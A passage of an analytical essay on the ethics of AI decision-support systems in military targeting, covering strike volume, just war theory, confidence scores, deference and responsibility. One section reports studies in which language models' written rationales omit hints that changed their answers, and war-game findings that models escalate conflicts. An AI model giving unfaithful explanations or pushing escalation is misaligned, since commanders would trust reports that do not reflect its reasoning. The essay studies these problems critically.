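They would also have to count the real targets each group missed. In Wolf's invented example, an army uses a profile to identify fighters. If it marks only people who match the whole profile, 99 of every 100 people it marks are fighters, but it misses half of the real fighters. If it accepts looser matches, it finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. An army using any method can therefore reduce wrongful strikes by being stricter about whom it marks. The reduction can be credited to the system only if the system marks fewer civilians while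 finding the same share of real targets.

The history of bombing seems to offer only a partial precedent for decision-support systems, which are meant to improve the choice of target rather than the accuracy of the strike. According to Chapa, half of American bombs in the Second World War fell within about 1,200 feet of the target, while laser-guided bombs in Vietnam reduced that distance to 25 feet. A commander with both kinds would struggle to justify dropping the older ones next to a hospital. But these figures measure only how close a bomb lands to its aim point, even if that point is a school. Whether a system improves the choice of target is much harder to test.

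Deciding whether a precaution is feasible also requires judgement. Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. If one in five of the targets an army selects is wrong, halving the error rate prevents 100 wrongful strikes in every 1,000. If only one in 100 is wrong, halving it prevents five. The same improvement might therefore be compulsory for one army and optional for another. The argument can also count against AI because, as Wolf points out, choosing a slower method without AI is itself a possible precaution if that method marks fewer civilians as targets.

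Even a proven fall in deaths might not settle whether it is right to use a system. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons but argue that the crucial moral question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly. Suppose a system cuts wrongful deaths from ten to five, but all five victims now belong to one community because its members' phone habits resemble those of fighters. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, mentions reports that biased data contributed to drone strikes that targeted people largely because of their apparent tribal affiliation. Saving five lives is still a strong reason to use the system, but the army would also have to find out whom the remaining errors harm, which an overall error rate doesn't show, and try to correct the bias.

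### The argument from volume

A lower error rate means fewer wrongful strikes only if the number of strikes doesn't rise too much:

1. AI lets a staff find and approve targets faster, so commanders order more strikes.
2. The number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate.
3. So if strikes increase by a larger factor than the error rate falls, a more accurate force hits more wrong targets.

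In a hypothetical campaign, a staff working without AI orders 100 strikes and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. With AI, its error rate falls to 5 per cent.

| | Without AI | With AI, same number of strikes | With AI, more strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Strikes on real targets | 90 | 95 | 475 |

Better accuracy prevents five wrongful strikes among the first 100, but the other 400 add 20 more. At a 5 per cent error rate, the staff could order up to 200 strikes without exceeding the original ten mistakes. For 500 strikes, the error rate would have to fall to 2 per cent. The table also leaves out civilian deaths in strikes on real targets, which would probably rise too.

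Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI-assisted attacks can reach a speed and scale at which meaningful precautions become difficult or impossible. Stewart and Hinds's *Algorithms of war* (2023) questions whether AI helps civilians and whether a faster tempo is a benefit. A Wavell Room article observes that a higher tempo often puts civilians at greater risk, which is why forces sometimes deliberately slow down, a technique called tactical patience.

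Supporters of AI can reply that the comparison is unfair because the larger campaign achieves more. It hits 19 real targets for each mistake, compared with nine in the smaller one. If the war required hitting 475 targets, the staff without AI would need about 528 strikes and make 53 mistakes. The argument from volume therefore applies mainly to strikes the army did not need to make.

One argument that the extra strikes are necessary is that a faster campaign may shorten the war. Suppose, for simplicity, that each mistaken strike kills one civilian. A campaign of 100 strikes a week with 10 per cent errors kills 10 civilians a week, or 100 over a ten-week war. A campaign of 500 strikes a week with 5 per cent errors kills 25 a week, so it does less harm only if the war ends in under four weeks. But war also kills through shelling, hunger and disease. If these cause another 40 deaths a week in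 either campaign, the slower war kills 500 people, and the faster one kills fewer if it ends within about seven and a half weeks.

A commander may have good reason to count those lives. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Chapa quotes, holds that attackers must predict both the harm an attack will cause and the harm it will prevent in current or future operations. But hitting more targets does not necessarily end a war sooner. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, recalls that American leaders in Vietnam treated the enemy body count as a measure of success and underestimated North Vietnam's will to continue. Anyone who defends a higher rate of strikes on the ground that it will shorten the war has to forecast when the enemy will give up. That depends on human intentions, for which software has some of its weakest evidence.

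Another reply is that people choose the number of strikes, and the software doesn't force the commander to order 500. A commander who stayed at 100 would make only five mistakes, and perhaps fewer if the staff used the time saved to check targets. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends the Israeli military on related grounds. It says that staff follow standing procedures when approving the software's suggestions, including steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians.

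This answers the question of blame well, because it places responsibility on the people who set the pace, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Klaus expects that once software speeds up planning, the faster pace will become standard, and staff who want to check the software's results will face pressure from their peers. Commanders who chose the pace must also be able to defend it. As Human Rights Watch puts it, a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions.

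### Whose advantage it is

So far the side using the software might be an invader or a defender. Some moral philosophers think this makes a great difference:

1. Better situational evaluation helps an army achieve its aims, whatever they are.
2. If those aims are unjust, it is better for the army to fail.
3. So better evaluation may be good in one army's hands and bad in another's.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to unnecessary risk, and concludes that armed forces have a duty to use drones when doing so keeps pilots and soldiers safe. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he says this duty holds only when the cause is just. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) likewise suggests that a duty to protect soldiers seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective.

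This rests on a dispute about whether soldiers on opposing sides are moral equals. Michael Walzer holds in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that they are. Soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because, by fighting, they endanger each other. They are responsible for how they fight, but their leaders are responsible for starting the war. Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, so an invader who kills him does wrong even while obeying every rule of war.

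Suppose an unjust invader adopts a decision-support system and then kills 1,000 defending soldiers instead of 500, but mistakenly kills only 50 civilians instead of 100. On Walzer's view, the invader's officers are fighting more justly than before, because they wrongly kill half as many people. On McMahan's view, the defenders' deaths are wrongful too, so the number of wrongful deaths has risen from 600 to 1,050. The invaders should stop fighting, but if they refuse, they should still spare the 50 civilians who would have died without the system.

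Critics quoted by Chapa object that a view like McMahan's cannot guide action, because it judges soldiers partly by facts they cannot know. An officer who must quickly decide whether to trust a label on a screen will usually believe his own side is in the right, and Walzer's rules at least tell him what to do. The objection is weaker for a government deciding whether to share targeting software with an ally, or a company deciding whether to sell it, because they can choose who receives the system and have time to ask what it will be used for.

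Governments may answer that they must adopt AI decision support because their rivals are doing so. A country defending itself justly has a moral reason to acquire such software if it would otherwise lose to an aggressor with better software. Renic thinks that arms races between great powers, optimism about technology and the profit motive "virtually guarantee" that AI will enter decisions about using force, but he does not defend this outcome.

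The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. For illustration, suppose a country gains 3 points if it alone adopts the software and loses 4 if only its rival does. If both adopt it, each loses 1 because of accidents and haste, and if neither does, both stay at zero. Each country does better by adopting the software whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither had it than if both did. They would have good reason to agree on limits if each could check that the other was keeping to them.

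The result depends on the numbers. If the software's advice is so bad that a country loses 5 points when both it and its rival adopt the software, the country does better not to adopt it, even after the rival has. Rivalry is therefore a reason to adopt a system only if it works, and the evidence on whether these systems work is incomplete. Rivalry also does not justify every way of using them. An enemy's use of AI to track trucks, for example, does not require an army to cut its own checks to 20 seconds. Klaus argues against assuming that AI will inevitably change military operations, and recommends weighing the risks and benefits first.

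### What a commander could have known

A commander with better information may also have less room for excuses:

1. People excuse a commander for harm that could not reasonably have been foreseen.
2. A good decision-support system lets the commander foresee more.
3. So a commander who has one has fewer excuses, and others may demand more of them.

Chapa supplies much of the basis for this argument. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between judging an act by the evidence available at the time and judging it by the facts. Suppose a commander expects plan A to kill ten civilians and plan B to kill 100, and chooses A. For reasons nobody could have discovered beforehand, A kills 100 and B would have killed ten. The commander made the right choice on the evidence but the wrong one on the facts, and does not deserve blame.

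In August 1998, for example, American missiles struck a site in Khost, Afghanistan, where intelligence had suggested that Osama bin Laden was meeting other al-Qaeda leaders. The missiles hit the intended place, but bin Laden was in Kandahar. Chapa points out that an army can bring the two kinds of judgement closer together by improving the evidence before a commander has to decide.

Decision support software could make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. The school in Minab had its own website. A staff that had to check every set of coordinates against public records by hand might plausibly say it had no time, but that excuse would be much weaker if software could do the check in minutes. Wolf suggests that the first precaution for a system that uses indirect signs to identify fighters is to establish how often it marks civilians. An army that never tried to measure this could hardly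 use its ignorance of the error rate as an excuse.

Because the law requires what is feasible, this standard is more demanding for well-equipped forces. A militia with binoculars has to check less than an army with 150 data sources. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, which limits an army's incentive to stay ignorant. The argument from precaution would also count against a government that refused a proven system to avoid blame.

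The best reply is that a commander does not know everything in the computer. Suppose a system holds 10,000 reports about a town, one of which mentions a school, and the staff can read 200 before the attack. If they choose reports at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of seeing that one. An investigator who later searches for "school" will find the report at once and may conclude that the staff ignored it.

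A fairer test is whether a reasonable officer using that display would have noticed the warning in the time available. If not, much of the blame may belong to whoever designed the display or set the deadline. Chapa also argues that armies must teach commanders how machine-learning models work, because someone can become proficient with a tool without learning to recognise when it fails. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* proposes that lawyers use the arrival of AI to re-examine the ideal decision-maker whom the law of war assumes.

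Some of the advantage from AI may not consist of knowledge. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, recalls the second game of the program's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, when it made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen once in 10,000 times. The move baffled expert commentators but later proved decisive. Simpson expects the greatest military advantage to come from recommendations of this kind. A commander who cannot see why such a recommendation is good has not learned anything about the battlefield from it, so it would be harsh to blame them for rejecting it. A system that reveals a school beside a target therefore raises what people may demand of a commander much more than a system that proposes a brilliant but puzzling plan.

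### Advice on whether to go to war

Senior commanders also advise governments on whether to fight at all. A self-described devil's advocate has argued that AI could improve these deliberations, but left open whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. The argument starts with the point that leaders often decide about war while tired, frightened and short of time. On 12 September 2001, for example, the advisers in the White House Situation Room were puffy-eyed from lack of sleep. Thirty interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers also suggest that they rely heavily on intuition when planning.

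On this view, AI should improve commanders' intuition, not replace it. A program could rank possible courses of action so that the staff develops fewer of them, whereas the Air Force tools produced 300 options for each problem. AI could also help commanders picture a campaign by drawing diagrams and simulating alternatives that challenge their assumptions. Wearable devices could warn them when they are too tired or stressed to think clearly.

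Forecasts might also prevent hopeless wars. One principle of just war theory forbids a state to go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record of applying it. In February 2022, for instance, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

But he doubts that software would do better. A program can't calculate the chance of success until someone defines success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent country, and choosing between these aims is a political decision. Some causes of victory, such as morale and luck, are also very hard to measure. In Libya in 2011, software would surely have predicted, correctly, a quick NATO victory, but NATO's leaders also needed to think about what would happen afterwards, when the country fell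 apart politically.

Renic worries that a precise-looking forecast would give leaders false confidence, and that working with such systems would encourage them to act when they should wait. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported that language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, probably because their training texts contain more about escalation than de-escalation. Those models are now old, but in Payne's later games none of the newer ones ever chose to make a concession. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, however, identified ways AI might slow decisions, which could be welcome when leaders are deciding whether to start a war.

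These objections apply least to the proposal to warn leaders about fatigue, because it doesn't require the software to predict what an enemy will do. Ranking courses of action is riskier. If a government asks for the best way to attack, the list may leave out the option of not attacking. The forecasts would also be very difficult to check, since there have been few comparable wars.

### Judging the whole planning process

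Ethical debate about military AI has focused on the moment of the strike, especially on autonomous weapons. Simpson argues that an army that wants to use AI responsibly must consider every use, including planning in headquarters. Klaus thinks decision-support systems deserve at least as much scrutiny as autonomous weapons, because they can influence how commanders use both those weapons and their human soldiers. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes how armed forces increasingly use such systems well before a strike, to plan attacks and anticipate harm.

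Wolf divides the selection of a target into stages. An army decides which kinds of people or objects it may lawfully attack, chooses a method for recognising them and picks the features the method will look for. It then applies the method to individual cases and locates the target. Mistakes at any stage can kill civilians, and Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions applies at every stage. In his example, lawyers carefully establish that a factory is a military target, but the pilots have orders to fly so high that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby.

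Suppose software produces a list of 1,000 supposed fighters, 100 of whom are civilians. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of the mistakes, 80 civilians remain on the list. If they caught twice as many, 60 would remain. But if the developers chose better features and halved the number of civilians on the original list, the same reviewers would leave only 40. Reviewers would have to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes to achieve that result through review alone. Investigators who looked only at the final approval would miss the more effective remedy.

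Dorsey (2025) argues that commanders must do everything the duties of constant care and precaution require before and during any assessment of proportionality. If the software estimates that an attack will kill five civilians, the staff should ask whether a different time or weapon would spare them before asking whether five deaths would be excessive.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that integrators, the people who connect a system's developers with its military users, have their own responsibilities and need to understand both groups. Their paper is about decisions to go to war, but in a targeting system, integrators might decide which databases to connect and whether the display shows how old a record is.

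This approach is dangerous because sharing responsibility among many people can leave no one responsible. It can also serve as a defence. Wolf notes that Israel responded to media reports about its systems by arguing that critics should consider the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without AI. This is reasonable, because a hasty approval matters less if others have already checked the target thoroughly. An army that makes this argument could support it by publishing how many wrong targets each stage removed.

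## How a commander should understand a machine's reasoning

A commander may see only a few words and a number, however thorough the earlier stages of planning were. For example, a screen might show a two-storey building in an occupied town beside the output "hostile headquarters, confidence 0.87, recommend strike". The 0.87 could refer to the claim about what the building is for ("headquarters"), the claim about who uses it and what they intend ("hostile"), or the advice to strike.

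### What 0.87 can mean

The confidence figure is most useful if it applies to the label "headquarters" and tests have shown that the software is well calibrated. The commander can then treat it as the probability that the building is a headquarters, provided the building is like those in the tests.

This town may be different. If half of the test buildings were headquarters, a score of 0.87 means that the evidence is about 6.7 times as likely to come from a headquarters as from another building. If only two buildings in every 100 in the town are headquarters, the same evidence gives a much lower probability:

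odds = 2/98 × 6.7 ≈ 0.14, so probability = 0.14 / 1.14 ≈ 12 per cent

An analyst may have had good reasons to pick out this building, which would raise the probability again. But the commander then needs to know whether the software has already counted those reasons.

The figure may also be a raw score. Many classifiers score a picture against each label they have learned, then scale the scores so that they add up to 1. If the developers included only "headquarters", "depot" and "barracks", 0.87 means the building looks much more like a headquarters than like a depot or a barracks. The classifier would have to give a school one of those three labels. A language model can write "confidence 0.87" as it writes any other text, without calculating it. Such figures are sometimes accurate, but only a test can show whether they are.

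Even if the 0.87 is well calibrated, there is a 13 per cent chance that the building is something else, and the figure does not show whether that is, say, an empty warehouse or a clinic with 40 patients. The output also omits the age of the images, who lives next door and what the army would lose by watching for another day. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system frames its recommendations can predispose people to accept them. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a building that is "87 per cent likely to be a headquarters" but hesitate if the screen showed the nearly equivalent "one chance in eight that this is not a headquarters".

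### Where the label becomes a value judgement

Before software can turn a probability into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how bad a mistaken strike is compared with how good a successful one is. In the simplest rule, the software recommends a strike when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the building is a headquarters, B is the benefit of destroying a headquarters and C is the cost of hitting something else. The probability therefore has to exceed C / (B + C).

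| Cost of a mistaken strike, as a multiple of the benefit of a successful one | Probability needed | Output at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Strike |
| 5 | 0.83 | Strike |
| 10 | 0.91 | Do not strike |
| 20 | 0.95 | Do not strike |

Under this rule, "recommend strike" at 0.87 implies that the harm of a mistaken strike is less than 6.7 times the benefit of a successful one. A commander who thinks the harm is 10 times the benefit should reject the recommendation even if every fact behind it is correct, and better pictures of the building would not settle that disagreement. The developers may never have thought about the ratio, but they still made a value judgement if they chose a cut-off of 0.8 because it produced a list of manageable length.

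The rule is also cruder than the law. It leaves out civilians who would die in a successful strike, and it treats doubt as a drawback to weigh. The 1977 Additional Protocol instead requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is civilian.

### Reading it as an instrument

A commander could treat the software's output as a pilot treats an altimeter reading. Pilots need to know what an altimeter measures and how large its error is likely to be, but not how it works. When the software labels a site as an enemy headquarters, the commander should ask whether anyone has tested the software on similar towns, how old its data are and whether the enemy has since changed how it hides its command posts.

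Treating the machine as a measuring instrument works reasonably well when it labels a building "headquarters", because the building either is one or isn't. It fails when the machine recommends a strike, because a recommendation doesn't measure anything. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, use the example of a satellite navigator. People trust it because they are used to it, it calculates correctly and the choice of a route rarely raises a moral problem. "Recommend strike" looks like "turn left", but it does raise a moral problem. The driver has also told the navigator where he wants to go, while a commander may not have told the machine what he wants to achieve.

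### Reading it as an adviser's word

Ross (2022) looks for a better comparison for opaque AI than other opaque systems, and the paper's title, *AI and the Expert*, suggests human experts. Commanders accept reports from intelligence officers without repeating their work. They consider how often an officer has been right about similar questions, and whether two officers who agree have relied on the same source. They can also ask what else a building in the report might be and what evidence would change the officer's mind.

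The record and the sources matter just as much with software, but the answers to such questions have a different value. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque. People often can't see into their own minds either, but giving a reason tends to commit them to it. An intelligence officer who says she identified the building by its radio masts will probably look for masts next time, and her colleagues will notice if she ignores them. Printing "radio masts" does not change how a program classifies the next building.

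Treating software as an adviser also encourages people to imagine a person behind the words. Johnson's *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* lists this tendency, called anthropomorphism, among the ways decision support may weaken human moral agency. Software has nothing at stake when it mistakes a headquarters for a clinic, whereas an officer who makes the same mistake risks her career and may lie awake over it.

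### Reading it as a reason to act

A system's recommendation to strike is at best evidence that there are good reasons for the strike. Those reasons might be that officers in a building are directing an attack, that destroying the building would disrupt the attack, and that few civilians are nearby. A commander who treats the recommendation itself as his reason could tell an investigator only that the system had recommended the strike. He can check whether he has better reasons by asking whether he could defend the order without mentioning the software.

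The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that opaque systems may shrink the space of moral reasons, in which people ask each other to justify what they do. A technical explanation would not necessarily restore it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes explaining an output from justifying a decision. A complete account of how a network weighed each pixel in an image of a building would not show that striking the building was right, but a commander with two independent reports about the building could justify the strike without knowing how the network worked.

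Acting on a machine's recommendation alone is most defensible when there is no time to think. Nalin and Tripodi point out that, against an incoming missile, an accurate but late human decision can do more harm than an imperfect machine decision made in time. But the crew's justification then depends on an earlier judgement, by people who had time to think, that crews should follow this system in this situation. A headquarters in a building that has stood for 30 years rarely requires such a fast decision.

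### Why a written rationale may not explain the answer

Suppose the software includes a language model, which adds a paragraph to the recommendation: "Three antennas are visible, couriers arrive hourly and guards control the entrance." The model produces this paragraph as it produces all its text, by predicting what should come next, and it has no dependable access to its own calculations. The paragraph may therefore not give the reasoning that led to the recommendation, even though it looks as if it does.

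A model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

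Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

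A commander's prompt might contain a similar hint, such as a note that corps headquarters already suspects the building. The model could change its answer because of that note but cite antennas as the reason. The commander would then think he had independent confirmation, when the model had only repeated his superiors' suspicion.

These figures cover only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, so they do not show that three-quarters of all rationales are false. Both models are also several generations old. Unprovoked contradictions seem to be rarer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave both questions the same answer, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o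 mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

A staff can use both methods itself. It can delete the line about corps headquarters' suspicion and run the question again, or ask the model for the evidence that the building is a clinic. If removing the suspicion changes the recommendation but removing the mention of the antennas does not, the rationale has left out information that affected the recommendation. The antennas are still worth checking, because a claim about the building can be true even if it did not affect the model's answer.

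### Whether a commander may defer

The three readings leave open whether a commander may simply follow a system with an excellent record. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz's *Deference to Opaque Systems and Morally Exemplary Decisions* (2024) as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Fritz considers a system that people know to be a reliable guide to the right action. Someone who defers to it may act less admirably, because they don't appreciate what makes the action right, but Fritz denies that this is a practical reason not to defer.

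The families living beside the supposed headquarters would probably agree, because they have more at stake in whether the strike is wrongful than in how admirably the commander reasoned. If he knew that the system's judgement was better than his and still relied on his own, he would be putting his moral development above their lives.

Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep both control and responsibility when they use a system to extend their will, even if that system is an autonomous weapon. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues argue that software that nominates targets may instead let people offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets".

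A commander who decides to destroy the enemy's radars and launches a missile that homes in on radar signals has made the decision himself, although nobody approves the final attack. He may decide very little if he instead approves each attack by clicking "accept" on every item in a list.

Fritz asks whether deferring leads to the right action, while Wood asks who has made the decision, so their views do not flatly contradict each other. An officer could defer for good reasons and still have offloaded the decision. The practical dispute is about whether Fritz's conditions ever hold in war, since the commander would have to know that the system is reliable both about what the building is and about what he ought to do.

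Many philosophers think that relying on someone else's word is more of a problem for moral questions than for factual ones. Covaci (2019) contrasts a student who accepts a professor's word on a point of physics, which seems fine, with someone who decides that capital punishment is wrong because a reliable moral expert told them so, which seems troubling. On this view, a commander may trust the machine's identification of a target as a headquarters but has to work out for himself whether to strike it.

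Others think the unease has no such consequence. The philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they should defer to anyone whose moral judgement is more reliable than their own. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, takes a middle position. If deferring is the only way someone can learn a moral fact without great difficulty, perhaps they should almost always defer, since they might otherwise do something impermissible. But deferring can still fall short of the ideal, just as it is better to be kind than to follow reliable instructions for kindness.

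### Proportionality as the test case

All these arguments assume that an adviser can be reliable about moral questions and that other people can find this out. Proportionality shows how hard that would be. Suppose the building really is a headquarters, and the staff expect a strike to kill 12 civilians in the flats next door. Software can learn to make such estimates because investigators can sometimes count the dead afterwards and compare the number with the estimate.

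Even this estimate contains a value judgement. An average of 12 deaths could mean that about 12 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10 per cent chance of killing 120 people and a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody. A program that treats these as equal reflects a view of risk that many commanders would reject.

No count made afterwards, however, can show whether 12 deaths are excessive. Developers could instead train the software on officers' opinions. If 87 of 100 officers called such a strike proportionate, the software might learn to output "proportionate, 0.87". This would look just like the score for the headquarters, but it would predict what officers would say about the attack rather than what is in the building. If all the officers had learned the same mistaken doctrine that such strikes are proportionate, the score would approach 1.

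Past orders would be no better as training data. A model trained on strikes in Gaza under the limits Abraham's sources described would treat those limits as normal. A prediction of officers' opinions could still be useful. If it showed that nearly all of his colleagues would call the strike excessive, the commander would have good reason to think again.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the law of war is based on an imagined human decision-maker who is free of emotion and personal bias and reasons objectively towards the best outcome. Even someone like this would need to know how much weight to give a life against the value of destroying a headquarters, and objectivity alone does not settle that. A machine's lack of emotion therefore does not by itself make it suited to the task.

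### Whether machines could learn to judge

Nalin and Tripodi are more hopeful. They accept that current systems cannot make ethical choices but suggest that future ones might make choices resembling those of humans. Developers could work from the top down, by writing principles such as the Ten Commandments into the software, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn from what people do. Nalin and Tripodi also recommend fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, so a system could rate an option as "almost right" or "not completely wrong".

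They take much of this from work on self-driving cars. In one proposal, a car starts with a rule for reducing harm in a crash, such as preferring injuries to deaths, then learns from people's choices in real and simulated crashes, and finally explains its decisions in ordinary language so that people can correct them. Judging by the evidence on written rationales, this last stage is harder than it sounds, because people might correct an explanation that did not produce the decision.

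Nalin and Tripodi acknowledge that a system trained on human behaviour would also learn human mistakes. It could therefore closely resemble people without judging any better than they do. Their standard for safe reliance is that the machine at its worst should outperform humans at their best. This makes sense for tasks such as intercepting missiles, but there is no agreed way to rank performance in judging proportionality.

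A machine's reasoning can also resemble a person's only superficially. In Touchent's board game, the language of the prompt strongly affected how often one model launched nuclear weapons. A person whose moral views changed with the language of the question would not seem to have settled views. Consistency is therefore a useful minimum test of a machine's moral advice, although a system could pass it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

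### Who answers for the error

Suppose the commander orders the strike and the building turns out to be a clinic. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine contributes to a harm but no person seems to be responsible for it. Nalin and Tripodi summarise how this could happen with autonomous weapons. Designers can say that the system kept learning after they finished it, or that they wrote the code long before the attack. Officers can say that they could not influence the machine's decision. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it is not a moral agent.

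With decision support, a human approves the strike, so the responsibility gap should be smaller. But if the commander could not have discovered the mistake, blaming him would be unfair, and he might be blamed only because he was the nearest person.

Nalin and Tripodi propose a catalogue that lists which systems suit which missions. If commanders deliberately use an unsuitable system, they are responsible for the result. If they use a suitable one and it fails in a way that investigators cannot trace to anyone's fault, people should treat the outcome like that of a human decision made in good faith. The catalogue would help investigators, but it could also contain mistakes. If it lists a system as suitable for towns when nobody has tested it there, the people who approved the entry are responsible for that mistake.

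A stronger reply to the idea of a gap is that people can foresee roughly how many errors a policy will produce without being able to foresee each one. If an army carries out 100 strikes without further checks, each with a calibrated probability of 0.87 that the target is a headquarters, it should expect about 13 to hit something else. Everyone who accepted that threshold had reason to expect about that many errors, so although the commander who destroyed the clinic could not have predicted that particular error, the people who set the policy had accepted errors like it.

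Those who field, tune and approve the system are therefore responsible for different things. Suppose a major lowered the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 because the staff wanted more targets. At the old setting, a building that scored 0.87 would not have reached the commander. The major should have to explain that change, the developers why "clinic" was not among the labels, and the commander what he checked. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) makes a similar point with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A person who designs a model to choose the track is still responsible when the model pulls the lever.

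A real gap in responsibility could remain when the error rate changes without warning, for example because the enemy has invented a new deception. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first strike that goes wrong this way, but the army should have noticed the problem by the tenth. Blame is also only one part of responsibility, and the state can still owe the survivors an explanation, compensation and a correction of the fault even if no individual was negligent.

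People may act as if there were a responsibility gap even if philosophers show that there isn't one. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which someone lets a machine decide partly to protect themselves from guilt. An officer who expects to share the blame with the software may check its recommendations less carefully, so an army has a practical reason to decide beforehand who is responsible for what.

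### Practical wisdom and the loss of skill

Deferring to a machine could also change the commander. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, base this worry on Aristotle. He distinguished technical skill from practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to work out what one ought to do in particular circumstances. Rules can't replace practical wisdom, because someone has to notice which features of a situation matter. Aristotle wrote that "we become just by doing just acts", and people acquire practical wisdom through practice too, as they do other virtues.

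Ringquist and Thompson argue that habits form whether or not anyone intends them. Officers get better at judging strikes by weighing each one carefully. If they accept each recommendation instead, accepting becomes a habit, and this could happen even if every recommendation were correct. The temptation to accept is greatest under time pressure, and they connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. They do not want officers to reject AI, and they say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

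Commanders have always left much of their thinking to their staffs. An order to strike may follow work by dozens of analysts, planners and lawyers, who practise judgement as they do it, and some of them later become commanders. If software takes over the junior officers' work, they may miss the experience that used to prepare them for command.

Another objection is that losing a skill may be acceptable if the software leads to better decisions overall. Suppose a commander makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time without software and 90 per cent with it, but only 70 per cent alone after years of relying on it. Relying on the software produces more right decisions as long as it is available more than half the time. But this calculation gives every decision equal weight, and the system may fail in the cases that matter most. Dobos and colleagues add that no system will resolve every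 dilemma in military life, and that veterans will need their moral judgement in civilian life.

There is little direct evidence that officers lose moral judgement in this way. Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements, and they use the war in Gaza only to show how much AI can speed up decisions. Dobos and colleagues' experiment tests an earlier step in the argument, whether people pay attention to the software at all.

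In that experiment, 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 short films while acting as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers varied whether the approaching person held a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and whether the screen showed correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

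Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. This counts against the assumption that people always hand over their judgement to a machine, but the cadets could see the rifle or the camera, whereas the commander in the invented case cannot see inside the building. An experiment with 12 films also cannot show what years of use would do. The Australian Army Research Centre, describing the project, noted that there was no evidence yet that such labels reduce errors or improve ethical decisions, so neither the hopes for the technology nor the fears about it had much support.

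Better evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, since the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random. The finding may also be less relevant to deciding whether 12 deaths are excessive than to recognising a headquarters, which is more like spotting a growth.

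In a military parallel, years of training mainly against missiles weakened skills that Patriot crews needed to track aircraft. That case also concerns technical skill, and nobody has shown that moral judgement fades in the same way.

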